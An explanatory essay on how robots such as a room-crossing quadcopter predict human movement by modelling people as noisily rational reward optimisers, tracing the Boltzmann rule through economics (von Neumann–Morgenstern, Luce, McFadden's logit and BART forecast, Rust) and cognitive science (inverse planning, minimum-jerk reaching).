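# Modelling people as reward optimisers in robot motion planning

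## What does it mean to say that a person optimises a reward function?

Robots that share space with people, such as delivery robots, indoor drones and self-driving cars, must plan around where those people will be a few seconds from now. In one common approach to predicting this, the robot's designers assume that each person chooses movements that score well on a *reward function*, a rule that gives each situation and action a number, higher for whatever the person supposedly prefers. The robot then uses that rule to compute the person's likely movements. Economists call the corresponding quantity utility, and roboticists cite both economics and cognitive science in defence of the approach. The robot's account of how a person chooses actions is called its *human model*.

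*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses an example small enough to check by hand. A quadcopter has to fly across a room 3.66 m square while a person walks about in it. It must stay out of a square 0.3 m wide centred on her, at any height, so it cannot pass overhead. She walks at about 1 m/s and can cross the room in less than four seconds. The quadcopter flies at 0.25 m/s at most in each direction, so it needs nearly 15 seconds to cross.

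A drone that reacted only to her present position would often react too late, since she can walk 1.2 m in the time the drone takes to move 0.3 m. Nor can it stay clear of every spot she could reach, because within two seconds she could walk to any point in a circle 4 m across, which is wider than the room. To get anywhere, the drone has to treat some of her possible movements as more likely than others.

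A robot could predict how people will move without using a reward function. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) includes one predictor that assumes people stay where they are and another that assumes they continue at their current velocity. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a range of models, from a person who continues as before, to one who acts optimally and disregards the robot, to one whom the robot can influence. The richer models need more computation, but they give the person a reason to change course. A forecast based on a destination can turn at a corner where a constant-velocity forecast would continue straight.

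### From states and actions to a prediction

The vocabulary comes from control engineering and reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to collect reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a *state* as the smallest set of variables that, together with future inputs, determines how a system will evolve. The walker's state is her position on the floor, given by two coordinates. An *action* is what she does next, here a step in some direction. The *dynamics* turn a state and an action into the next state (her old position plus the step), and a *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and actions. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, either a single action or a probability for every available action.

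Reward is immediate, and a sensible walker looks further ahead than that. If a table stands in her way, her first step may take her no closer to the door. The *Q-value* of an action deals with this by adding up the reward for taking the action now and the reward she can expect afterwards if she acts well from then on. In the notation of Gammelli and colleagues,

Q(x, u) = R(x, u) + γ · E[ max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) ]

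where x is the state, u the action, x′ the state that follows, E an average over whatever is uncertain about x′, and γ a discount factor, at most 1, that can make later reward count for less. The definition refers to itself, one step later each time, which is how it comes to cover the whole future.

The central assumption in Fisac and colleagues' work is that the robot models the human as optimising a reward function r_H(x_H, u_H; θ), where x_H is the human's state and u_H is her action. θ (theta) stands for the *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in the function. These may be weights on measurable quantities such as speed, the weights of a neural network, or the coordinates of the place she is heading for. The robot's reward function for the human is either learned beforehand from *demonstrations*, which are recordings of human behaviour, or encoded by its designers. The survey *Human Motion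 Trajectory Prediction* (2019) divides the field in the same way, into methods that start from a pre-defined cost (reward with the sign reversed) and methods that infer the cost from observed behaviour. r_H does not depend on the robot, so the modelled person walks as though the robot were not there. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives a more general form in which the human's reward also depends on the robot's actions.

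For the drone, the designers wrote the reward by hand. It is minus the distance walked, on the condition that she ends at her goal g. That gives

Q(x, u; g) = −‖u‖ − ‖x + u − g‖

The first term is the length of the step. The second is the straight-line distance she still has to go after it, since walking straight is the best she can do from there.

If she maximised Q exactly, every action except the best would have probability zero, and a single sidestep would be an event the model had declared impossible. So the robot uses a softer rule, the *noisily rational* or Boltzmann model:

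P(u | x; β, θ) = exp(β Q(x, u; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′; θ))

The sum is over all the actions u′ available to her. The exponential turns each Q-value into a positive weight, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one. Economists arrived at the same rule independently. The number β (beta), zero or larger, is the *rationality coefficient*. *SHARP* (2021), another planning method built on the rule, also calls it the inverse temperature, a term from physics.

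Researchers still routinely use the formula. For example, *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a robot that moves among several people at once.

### Four possible steps

Suppose the walker stands 4 m from her goal and can step 1 m forward, left, right or back. A forward step leaves 3 m to go, so its Q-value is −1 − 3 = −4. A sidestep leaves √17 m, about 4.12, and scores −5.12. A step back leaves 5 m and scores −6. Putting these into the formula for three values of β gives:

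| Step | Q-value | β = 0.05 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −4 | 0.26 | 0.56 | nearly 1 |
| Left | −5.12 | 0.25 | 0.18 | about 0.00001 |
| Right | −5.12 | 0.25 | 0.18 | about 0.00001 |
| Back | −6 | 0.24 | 0.08 | about 0.000000002 |

At β = 0 each step would have probability 0.25 exactly. At 0.05 the goal hardly matters to the prediction. At 10 the robot in effect rules out everything but the forward step. (The values 0.05 and 10 are the fixed settings against which Fisac and colleagues compare their own method.)

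The probabilities of the actions depend only on the differences between their Q-values. The forward step's Q-value is 2 higher than the backward step's, so the forward step is exp(2β) times as likely: 1.1 times at β = 0.05, 7.4 times at β = 1, and several hundred million times at β = 10. Adding the same constant to every Q-value therefore does not change the probabilities, while doubling every Q-value has the same effect as doubling β. This means β is meaningful only relative to the units of the reward. Measuring the room in feet instead of metres multiplies every Q-value by 3.28, so β must be divided by 3.28 to give the same forecast. Lu and colleagues let β take the values 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5 for shoppers in a grocery store, but they build Q from squared distances, so their 1.5 cannot be compared directly with the drone's 10.

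The model is also slightly inconsistent. The Q-value of the first step assumes that she acts optimally from then on, but the formula makes her choices noisy at every step. At β = 1, she has only about an 11 per cent chance of taking four forward steps in a row and arriving by the direct route.

The choice of reward can matter as much as β. If the walker has a fifth option, standing still, its Q-value is 0 − 4 = −4, the same as stepping forward, because this reward penalises distance but not time. At β = 10, the robot then expects her to stand still with probability one half. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), on robots that infer the goal a user is steering towards, scores each action by the progress it makes minus a weight λ times the effort it takes. With λ = 1 and one-second steps, this score gives the walker the same probabilities as before, including the tie. Any λ below 1 breaks the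 tie in favour of walking forward.

The value of β depends partly on what the designers left out of the robot's model, although the name "rationality coefficient" suggests that it measures something about the person. Someone who steps around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but if the robot's model doesn't include the spill, her path looks erratic and a low β fits it best. For that reason, Fisac and colleagues prefer to call β the robot's confidence in its model.

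### Predicting a person versus adopting her aims

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) separates two uses for the result. An engineer can give the inferred reward to a machine as its own objective, as in a well-known project that taught a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from expert flights. The engineer can also use it to predict what someone else will do, as in early work on the routes of taxi drivers, and this is the use discussed here. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) makes the same distinction for cars. It says that automation is the most common reason to learn a reward, but that a car that can infer other drivers' rewards may also predict their actions better.

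A reward function that predicts a person's behaviour well can easily differ from the one a robot should optimise. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a robot can learn from someone's morning routine that she wants coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee". They want it to help her get some. Imitation can be wrong even where it seems natural, as in driving. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* cites evidence that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do themselves, so a reward that predicts their own driving well would be the wrong one to install in their car.

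Predicting a person also takes less knowledge of her reward function than acting on her behalf does. A toy problem from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrates this, though they use it for another purpose. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and can make two items in total. If she does what is best for herself, she makes two paperclips whenever θ is above 0.5, so knowing whether it is above 0.5 is enough to predict her choice. A robot working for her can make 90 of one item or 50 of each, and should make only paperclips if θ is above 0.56. If θ is 0.52, 90 paperclips are worth 46.8 to her, while the mixed batch is worth 50. The robot therefore needs to know θ more precisely to act for her than to predict her. Similarly, if a drone's forecast puts a walker in the right places at the right times, it does no harm that the reward function behind the forecast leaves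 out most of what she cares about.

### Computing rewards, or moving as if one did

"She optimises a reward function" may be a claim about her thinking, that she puts a value on each option, compares the values and takes the best. It may also be a weaker claim about her behaviour alone, that she moves *as if* she had done this. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, locates the weaker reading in standard economic theory, where economists build a utility function from observed preferences and take no position on what produces them. The stronger reading belongs to neuroeconomics, the study of choice through the brain, where researchers treat value as something that the brain represents and that produces choices.

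Sripada defends the stronger reading for a broad range of decisions. Part of the evidence is that activity in certain brain regions rises with the expected value of what people are offered, whether food, money or social gains. Sripada also acknowledges that the evidence is disputed, and that people who use a *heuristic*, a simple rule of thumb, do not choose directly by overall value.

*Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* (Piantadosi and Hayden, 2015) proves that, for a large class of choices between two options, choices alone cannot show whether a person computes the value of each option. Take one gamble with a 0.6 chance of winning 10 and another with a 0.5 chance of winning 14. Someone who computes expected values gets 6 and 7 and picks the second. Someone else picks it without working out what either gamble is worth, because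 she sees that the prizes differ by a larger proportion than the chances do (33 per cent against 18, relative to their averages) and so takes the bigger prize. The two rules agree on every such pair, so no amount of choice data could tell these people apart. Brain recordings do not straightforwardly show that people compute values, either. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* points out that brain activity can track value even when no comparison on a single scale takes place.

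A robot planner needs only the weaker claim, that people move as the formula predicts. The drone stays clear of the walker if she moves that way, whatever is happening in her head. The stronger claim, that the formula also describes how people decide where to move, would still be useful, because it would give some reason to trust the model's forecasts in rooms and situations where nobody has collected data.

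The weaker claim still rules out some patterns of choice, and people can violate it. In a standard example described by Sripada, an employer likes two job candidates about equally, one with the better personality and the other with the better work ethic. A third candidate then applies who closely resembles the first. In experiments of this sort, the first candidate's share of the choices falls sharply while the second's stays about the same. The noisily rational formula cannot produce this result with fixed values, because it gives three equally valued options a third of the choices each, whatever the value of β. The second candidate's share should therefore have fallen from a half to a third.

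## What does economics show about people as utility maximisers?

Fisac and colleagues defend their human model in a single sentence, writing that extensive work in econometrics and cognitive science has shown that "human behavior can be well ...". They cite three works: the 1944 book in which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern founded game theory, a 1959 book on choice by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, and a cognitive science study by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe of how people read each other's goals. The two books are famous for mathematical results, which show that if a person's choices satisfy certain conditions, a certain formula describes those choices. The results don't show whether real people satisfy the conditions. Better evidence comes from economists who later used a formula like Luce's to forecast how commuters would travel.

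### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered choices between *lotteries*, options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. Write A ≼ B when a person likes B at least as much as A. The theorem rests on four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, A ≼ B or B ≼ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
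- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: mixing both A and B with the same chance of some third lottery C never changes which of the two she prefers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the result. A person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

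EU(L) = Σ p_k · u(O_k)

where p_k is the probability of outcome O_k. The same entry explains how to find the numbers. Someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Offer her a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she would as soon have the lottery as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, and Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok scores 0.75. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. Any other function a·u + b, with a positive, represents her preferences equally well.

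A result of this kind is called a representation theorem. It establishes that a person's preferences obey the axioms exactly when she ranks lotteries as if by the expected value of some u. The proof doesn't rely on observations of people, so only experiments can show whether people fit either description. In a well-known pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people violate independence.

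The theorem also places no limit on what u rewards. A woman who consistently prefers long walks to short ones has a utility function, and so does one who heads straight for the door. The theorem therefore doesn't support the drone designers' choice of reward, minus the distance walked, or their assumption that the value of a path is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Even a person who satisfies the axioms need not have anything like u in her head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, several philosophers have objected that a theorist who can represent someone as maximising expected utility with coherent degrees of belief can also represent her as having incoherent degrees of belief and failing to maximise expected utility.

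Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory also has no counterpart to β, because their chooser never takes the option she likes less. Doubling u doesn't change the choices their theory predicts, whereas doubling the Q-values in the noisily rational model makes the person much more predictable. Fisac and colleagues need Luce's theory to account for noisy choice.

### Luce's choice axiom

Luce started from probabilities. Let P_T(x) be the probability that a person picks x when the options are the set T. Take a smaller set S within T that contains x, and let P_T(S) be the probability that her pick from T falls somewhere in S. Luce's axiom, for the case where no option has probability zero, is

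P_T(x) = P_S(x) · P_T(S)

A diner's chance of ordering the trout from a full menu is therefore her chance of ordering a fish dish multiplied by her chance of choosing the trout from a fish-only menu.

The ratio rule follows in two lines. Dividing by P_T(S) gives P_S(x) = P_T(x) / P_T(S), and P_T(S) is simply the sum of P_T(y) over every y in S. Now let T be the set of all the options there are, and write v(y) for P_T(y). Then, for any smaller menu S,

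P_S(x) = v(x) / Σ v(y)

with the sum over the options in S. Each option has a fixed positive strength v, and the person picks it in proportion to its share of the total strength on offer. It follows that the ratio of two options' probabilities, v(x)/v(y), is the same whatever else is available. Economists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

The walker in the drone's room obeys this rule. At β = 1, she steps forward with probability 0.56 and left with probability 0.18. If a wall behind her rules out the backward step, these probabilities rise to 0.61 and 0.20, but she is still about three times as likely to step forward as left.

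Every positive number is the exponential of some other number, so we can write each strength v(x) as exp(βQ(x)), where Q(x) = ln v(x) / β. Substituting this into the ratio rule gives the noisily rational formula, but it only renames the strengths. The formula becomes a substantive claim about people when someone specifies Q independently of v, for instance as minus the distance to the door. Luce's axiom could hold even for a walker whose strengths had nothing to do with distance.

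The axiom is simple but hard to test. According to *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus*, Luce's own characterisation of the rule requires data on every possible menu, which most experiments and surveys cannot supply. Luce concluded that a reliable test would need very large samples. Some experiments favour rival theories, such as "normalisation", the idea that the brain scales the value of each option by the values of the others on offer. In one study cited by Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017), a normalisation model explained people's choices better than other models that also relax the independence property.

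### Hidden tastes instead of errors

The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula from a model in which nobody makes mistakes. In this *random utility model*, the utility of option i is U_i = V_i + ε_i. The researcher can compute V_i from what she observes, such as fares and travel times. The term ε_i covers everything she cannot observe, such as a bad knee, a dislike of crowds or an errand on the way. The traveller knows both terms and always takes the option with the highest total, so the choice looks random only to the researcher.

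The formula that results depends on how the ε_i vary. In Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, as in most textbook treatments, they are independent of each other and follow an extreme value distribution, also known as the Gumbel distribution. With its scale set to 1, the probability that ε_i is below some number e is exp(−exp(−e)). Option i wins if every rival's ε_j is smaller than V_i − V_j + ε_i. Multiplying those probabilities together, weighting by the density of ε_i and substituting t = exp(−ε_i) leaves

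P(i) = ∫ exp(−t · Σ exp(V_j − V_i)) dt = exp(V_i) / Σ exp(V_j)

where t runs from zero to infinity and the sums cover all the options. Economists call this the *logit* model. If the hidden terms are more or less spread out, a factor β appears in front of each V, and their standard deviation is about 1.28/β.

Because the drone's Q-values are in metres, this lets us interpret β in terms of distance. At β = 1, the hidden part of the walker's utility for each step has a standard deviation equivalent to 1.28 m of walking. At β = 10 it is 13 cm, and at β = 0.05 it is more than 25 m. This interpretation is consistent with Fisac and colleagues' view of β as confidence in the model.

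Economists estimate V from data. They usually write it as a weighted sum of attributes, such as θ₁ × fare + θ₂ × minutes, and choose the weights that make people's observed choices most probable. At those weights, the average fare and journey time of the options people chose match the averages the model predicts. Roboticists estimate the weights on features from demonstrations in much the same way. Neither group can separate the size of the weights from β using choices alone, so economists typically set β to 1, and the estimated weights then include its effect. This doesn't affect the ratio θ₂/θ₁, which is the amount of money a saved minute is worth to the traveller.

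A model fitted to existing options can forecast demand for one that does not exist yet, because its weights belong to attributes rather than to particular options (University of Chicago lecture handout on logit models, 2023). McFadden tried this in the 1970s.

### Forecasting a railway before it opened

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system, or BART, was then under construction around San Francisco. The standard planning tool was the gravity model, which divides a city into zones and predicts the traffic between them from their size and the travel time. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls that his team instead surveyed individual travellers before the trains ran, fitted a logit model to their choices, and interviewed the same people again in 1975. For journeys to work, the forecasts and the outcomes were:

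| Mode | Forecast | Actual | Forecast minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 points |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 points |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 points |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 points |

The official forecast for BART had been about 15 per cent. McFadden's forecast was off by a tenth of a percentage point, although none of the travellers had used BART when he made it. This is far stronger evidence for utility models than either theorem, because the forecast could have been wrong.

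It is also less precise than the bottom row suggests. McFadden writes that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons": it overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how much they would use buses. He adds that economists have since learned that people pursue their own interests less consistently than simple theories imply. He thinks such forecasts are often roughly right because people learn rules that keep them from straying too far from those interests, which supports the "as if" reading of the model.

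Robot motion planning also requires a different kind of forecast. McFadden needed to predict what share of a population would take the train, and errors about individuals can cancel out in that share. A drone has to predict where one particular woman will be in two seconds, so it doesn't benefit from this averaging.

### Choices that unfold over time

A commuter chooses a mode of transport once a day, but a walker chooses a sequence of steps, each of which changes what she can do next. In 1987, John Rust extended the logit model to sequences of this kind in a study of the maintenance manager for the buses of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month the manager could keep a bus's engine running, at a cost that rose with its mileage, or pay to replace it. Rust inferred the costs from the record of replacements, which is essentially what computer scientists began to call inverse reinforcement learning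 about a decade later.

In Rust's *dynamic discrete choice* model, every option receives a fresh Gumbel-distributed shock in every period. The person sees the current shocks before choosing, but knows only the distribution of future ones. If the shocks average zero, the expected value of her best option in the next state x′ is (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(x′, u′)), a "soft" maximum. The Q-value is then

Q(x, u) = R(x, u) + γ · E[ (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(x′, u′)) ]

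and she chooses by the usual exponential rule. The soft maximum replaces the ordinary one in the drone's Q-value, and it removes the inconsistency there, since the person now allows for her own future shocks.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a standard method in robotics, and its version for random dynamics leads to the same pair of equations. Given the same reward, discount factor and β, the two models assign the same probability to every action, but their justifications differ. Rust assumes that the person maximises utility exactly, subject to shocks the observer cannot see, whereas the maximum-entropy method selects the highest-entropy distribution that matches the demonstrations, which requires no theory of why the person's behaviour varies.

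As a side effect, the soft maximum makes a state with n equally good ways onward worth ln(n)/β more than a state with only one. At β = 1, in the drone's units, the modelled walker would go 1.1 m out of her way to reach a spot with three equally good onward routes. That is reasonable if the routes really differ, since one may turn out to be less crowded when she gets there, but it makes no sense if they are slight variants of one route.

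### Red buses, blue buses and trajectories

Economists call this the duplicates problem, and the University of Chicago handout includes McFadden's illustration of it. Suppose commuters split equally between driving and a red bus, and the bus company then paints half of its buses blue. As with the job candidates in Sripada's example, the logit model now gives each option a third, so repainting the buses cuts the predicted share of drivers from a half to a third. The common-sense prediction is that half will still drive and a quarter will take each colour of bus.

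The problem comes from assuming that the hidden terms are independent. Whatever makes someone dislike the red bus, such as the wait at the stop, makes her dislike the blue one equally. This problem may show up slightly in the BART figures. A new train resembles a bus more than it resembles a car, so it should take a disproportionate number of its riders from the buses. A logit model that leaves this out will predict too many bus riders and too few people driving alone. McFadden's model made both errors, though his other errors could also account for them.

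Transport planners can often spot near-duplicates by looking at the list of options. With movement there is no natural list, because a path can always shift by another centimetre. In Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, the authors, who include Fisac and Dragan from the drone project, argue that roboticists carried Luce's rule over to trajectories without dealing with this. The usual trajectory version of the model is

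p(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / ∫ exp(R(ξ̄)) dξ̄

where ξ (xi) is a trajectory, R its total reward with β absorbed into it, and the integral covers every trajectory available. Suppose one path leads left around an obstacle and an equally good one leads right. Each has probability 0.5. Add two more paths on the right, almost identical to the first, and the probability of going left drops to 0.25. Real spaces contain such imbalances everywhere. A path that squeezes between two obstacles has few near neighbours, while a path across open floor has a great many.

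The drone's own rule avoids part of the problem because it scores single steps. At a fork where the best routes left and right are equally long, the first step either way has the same Q-value, so the rule gives each a probability of one half, however many variants of the routes lie beyond. But steps can also be duplicates. If the designer replaces the walker's single step to the right with three nearly identical ones, then at β = 1 her probability of going forward falls from 0.56 to 0.41 and her probability of going right rises from 0.18 to 0.40, even though only the list of actions has changed. Spacing the steps evenly in all directions helps, unless a wall or a table removes some of them.

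### Discounting similar paths

Bobu and colleagues built their remedy on an idea from economics called the attribute rule, in which a person first chooses an attribute and then chooses among the options that have it. The commuter decides between car and bus, and only then between red and blue. Paths do not fall into such neat categories, so the LESS model (for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections") uses a graded measure of similarity:

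p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ̄) dξ̄

Here s(ξ, ξ̄) is largest when two trajectories have identical features and falls along a bell curve as their features diverge. The integral therefore measures how crowded ξ is by trajectories with similar features, and more crowding reduces its weight. In the example with one path on the left and three on the right, the crowding is 1 for the left path and 3 for each right path. The weights are therefore 1, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓, and the probability of going left returns to 0.5.

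With a finite set of distinct paths, the model reduces to the Boltzmann model if the bell curve is so narrow that no two paths count as similar, or so wide that all paths count as equally similar. Bobu and colleagues set the width automatically by fitting a density to a sample of trajectories.

To test which model describes people better, they recruited 80 participants online and excluded three who failed an attention check. A control group saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and two equally short paths around it. A bad path through the obstacle served as the attention check. In this group, 47.5 per cent chose the left path. A second group of 37 saw the same grid with two more equally short paths on the right. Based on the control group's preference, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23 per cent of the second group will go left. If the three right-hand paths are treated as exact duplicates,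 LESS predicts that the share will stay at 47.5 per cent. In the experiment, 15 people, or 41 per cent, went left.

A chi-square test found that that result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). With 37 people, the second finding is only weak evidence for LESS. A 95 per cent confidence interval around 15 out of 37 runs from roughly 26 to 57 per cent, which is compatible with many other models. The test also overstates the evidence against the Boltzmann model, because it treats the control group's 47.5 per cent as exact when it came from only about 40 people. Allowing for sampling error in both groups raises the p-value to about 0.08.

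Failing to find a difference does not show that two things are equal, so Bobu and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a gap larger than some margin. Researchers should choose the margin beforehand, but Bobu and colleagues had no basis for choosing one, so they calculated the smallest margin each model would pass. Measured as a distance between probability distributions, this was 0.22 for LESS and 0.39 for Boltzmann. For a simple left-right split, these correspond to gaps of about 16 and 28 percentage points. LESS has the smaller margin, but its predictions could still be off by up to 16 points, so the test does not show that it matches people's behaviour. When they compared all four paths separately, the margins were closer together, at 0.29 for LESS and 0.36 for Boltzmann, because participants favoured one of the right-hand paths and neither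 model predicted that.

The study provides fair evidence that people group similar routes together, at least when choosing among four lines on a screen. It does not test the graded similarity measure, the part of LESS meant for continuous movement.

Bobu and colleagues also examined how well a robot can infer a reward from demonstrations using each model. The Boltzmann model assigns a low probability to a demonstrated path with many close neighbours, because the neighbours inflate the denominator, so the robot learns too little from such a path and too much from one with few neighbours. In simulations with known rewards, each model inferred the rewards better when the simulated people behaved according to that model, so the advantage of LESS depends on whether real people behave as it predicts.

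Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug in tasks such as keeping the mug away from a laptop. An arm with seven joints has too many possible trajectories to list, so the robot has to work from a random sample. A good method should reach similar conclusions from different samples. With a single demonstration of the laptop task, LESS was more consistent than Boltzmann for samples of 10, 30 and 100 trajectories, and no different for 300 or 1,000. When the robot pooled the demonstrations of all 12 people, Boltzmann was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so the experiment could not establish which model's conclusions were more accurate, and Bobu and colleagues leave open whether Boltzmann is preferable when a robot has enough varied demonstrations.

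## What does research on the mind and on movement add?

The cognitive science study that Fisac and colleagues cite, *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), is about how an observer works out where someone is heading. Because it studied people watching movement rather than people moving, it is indirect evidence for a drone's model of a walker. More direct evidence comes from motor control, the study of how the brain moves the body, where researchers have measured whether people's movements minimise a cost and what people do when the cost changes.

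### How observers infer goals

Baker and colleagues propose that observers have a rough model of how others plan, and that they run it in reverse. Planning leads from a goal to actions, so an observer who has seen the actions can use Bayes' rule to get back to the goal:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The last factor is how likely each goal seemed beforehand. The factor before it uses the same noisily rational formula as the drone, with a penalty proportional to the distance moved. Standing still carries the same penalty as moving one square, which avoids the tie between waiting and walking in the drone's reward.

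Suppose the earlier walker, whose door was 4 m ahead, could also choose a second door 4 m to her left. An observer who assumes β = 1 expects her to step forward with probability 0.56 if she wants the door ahead and 0.18 if she wants the other one. If the observer initially considers the doors equally likely, seeing her step forward raises the probability that she wants the door ahead from 0.5 to 0.75. A second step forward raises it to 0.92.

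*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), a longer article, covers the two tasks in the 2007 paper and adds a third. Participants from MIT (16 for each of the first two tasks and 23 for the third) watched a dot move around a grid 17 squares wide. The experimenters told them the dots were intelligent aliens. In the first task, the grid had three marked goals and a wall, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, they saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, they watched up to four complete journeys by one alien, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place.

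The article compares people's average ratings with four models of the alien. These are the correlations, after a cross-validation procedure that guards against overfitting:

| Assumption about the alien | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may visit one other place first | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
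| It wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last row is a rule of thumb that involves hardly any reasoning about plans, and in the first task it does almost as well as the best planning model. Their predictions differ in a small group of trials. In some of these, the alien went around the wall although there was a gap, and its latest moves suited goals A and B equally well. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an alien heading for B would have saved distance by using the gap. Under the rule of thumb, the two goals are about equally likely. These trials are better evidence for inverse planning than the high correlations are, because they show that people considered a route the alien did not take.

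No single planning model matches people's ratings best in all three tasks. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose whichever kind of goal best explains the behaviour. In each task, the model closest to people's ratings also made the aliens' paths most probable. The best-fitting β, which in these experiments describes the observer's expectations, varied too. It was 2 in the first task, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. The instructions for the second task mentioned that scientists were unsure how the aliens chose where to go, which may have led participants to expect more erratic behaviour.

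Infants seem to have similar expectations. In a 1995 study, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues repeatedly showed 12-month-olds a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Once the barrier was removed, the infants looked longer when the circle made its familiar jump than when it went straight across, which psychologists interpret as surprise at the pointless detour. Infants who had first seen the circle jump with nothing in its way showed no such difference. According to Baker and colleagues, later experiments found that infants who knew any two of the goal, the action and the surroundings could infer the third. Liu and Spelke (2017) write that by the age of five children assume that people plan their actions to maximise utility, but that the origins of this ability remain an open question.

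### From observers to actors

In all of these experiments, the experimenters drew the dots' paths themselves instead of recording real people's movements. The results therefore show that observers expect efficient routes, but not whether real people take them.

People get through crowds by anticipating one another, which is some evidence that their mental model of other people is roughly right, but a model can be useful and still mistaken. Many people believe that a ball leaving a curved tube will keep curving, and they manage to catch balls anyway. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that our model of other people, like our model of physics, is simpler than the truth. They also think that people may navigate flat spaces nearly optimally, and they leave it to future research to compare our model of other people with how people actually behave.

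The gap would narrow if *simulation theory* were correct. On this view, an observer interprets other people by imagining having various goals and using her own planning machinery to see what she would do, without a separate theory of other people. Her judgements would then reveal how she plans her own movements. Inverse planning is equally compatible with the rival view that people do have such a theory. Baker and colleagues propose testing this by measuring how people plan their own routes in a setting and checking whether inverting those plans predicts how the same people interpret others there.

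Ho and Griffiths (2021) distinguish two kinds of model in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, a review written for robot engineers. A *forward model* predicts what a person will do, and this is the kind a drone needs. People's own *inverse models* describe how they interpret someone else's behaviour, which matters when a robot's intentions need to be understood. Ho and Griffiths report good progress on inverse models but write that the rationality assumption in forward models "turns out to be false". Their evidence comes mostly from choices between gambles. Whether people walk and reach efficiently is a separate question, which motor control researchers have studied for decades.

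### Movement as the minimum of a cost

A person can move her hand from a cup to a plate along infinitely many paths, and at any number of speeds along each one, yet people's reaches look much alike. Flash and Hogan (1985), in *The coordination of arm movements*, explained this with a single cost. *Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes, and their model selects the movement with the least squared jerk in total:

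C = ½ ∫ [ (d³x/dt³)² + (d³y/dt³)² ] dt

where x and y are the coordinates of the hand and the integral runs from the start of the reach to its end. The calculus of variations shows that each coordinate of the best movement is a fifth-degree polynomial in time. Such a polynomial has six coefficients, and six conditions determine them: the hand starts and finishes in given places, with zero speed and zero acceleration at both ends. For a reach of length D that lasts a time T, the distance covered is

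s(t) = D (10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵), with τ = t/T

The model therefore predicts a straight path and a smooth, symmetrical rise and fall in speed, peaking halfway through at 1.875 times the average. Flash and Hogan found that it matched the general form and the measured details of people's two-dimensional arm movements.

In the minimum-jerk theory, the minimum cost of a reach is proportional to D²/T⁵, where D is the distance and T is the duration. A slower reach therefore always has a lower cost, so the researcher has to supply the duration. The theory also doesn't explain why the brain would minimise jerk.

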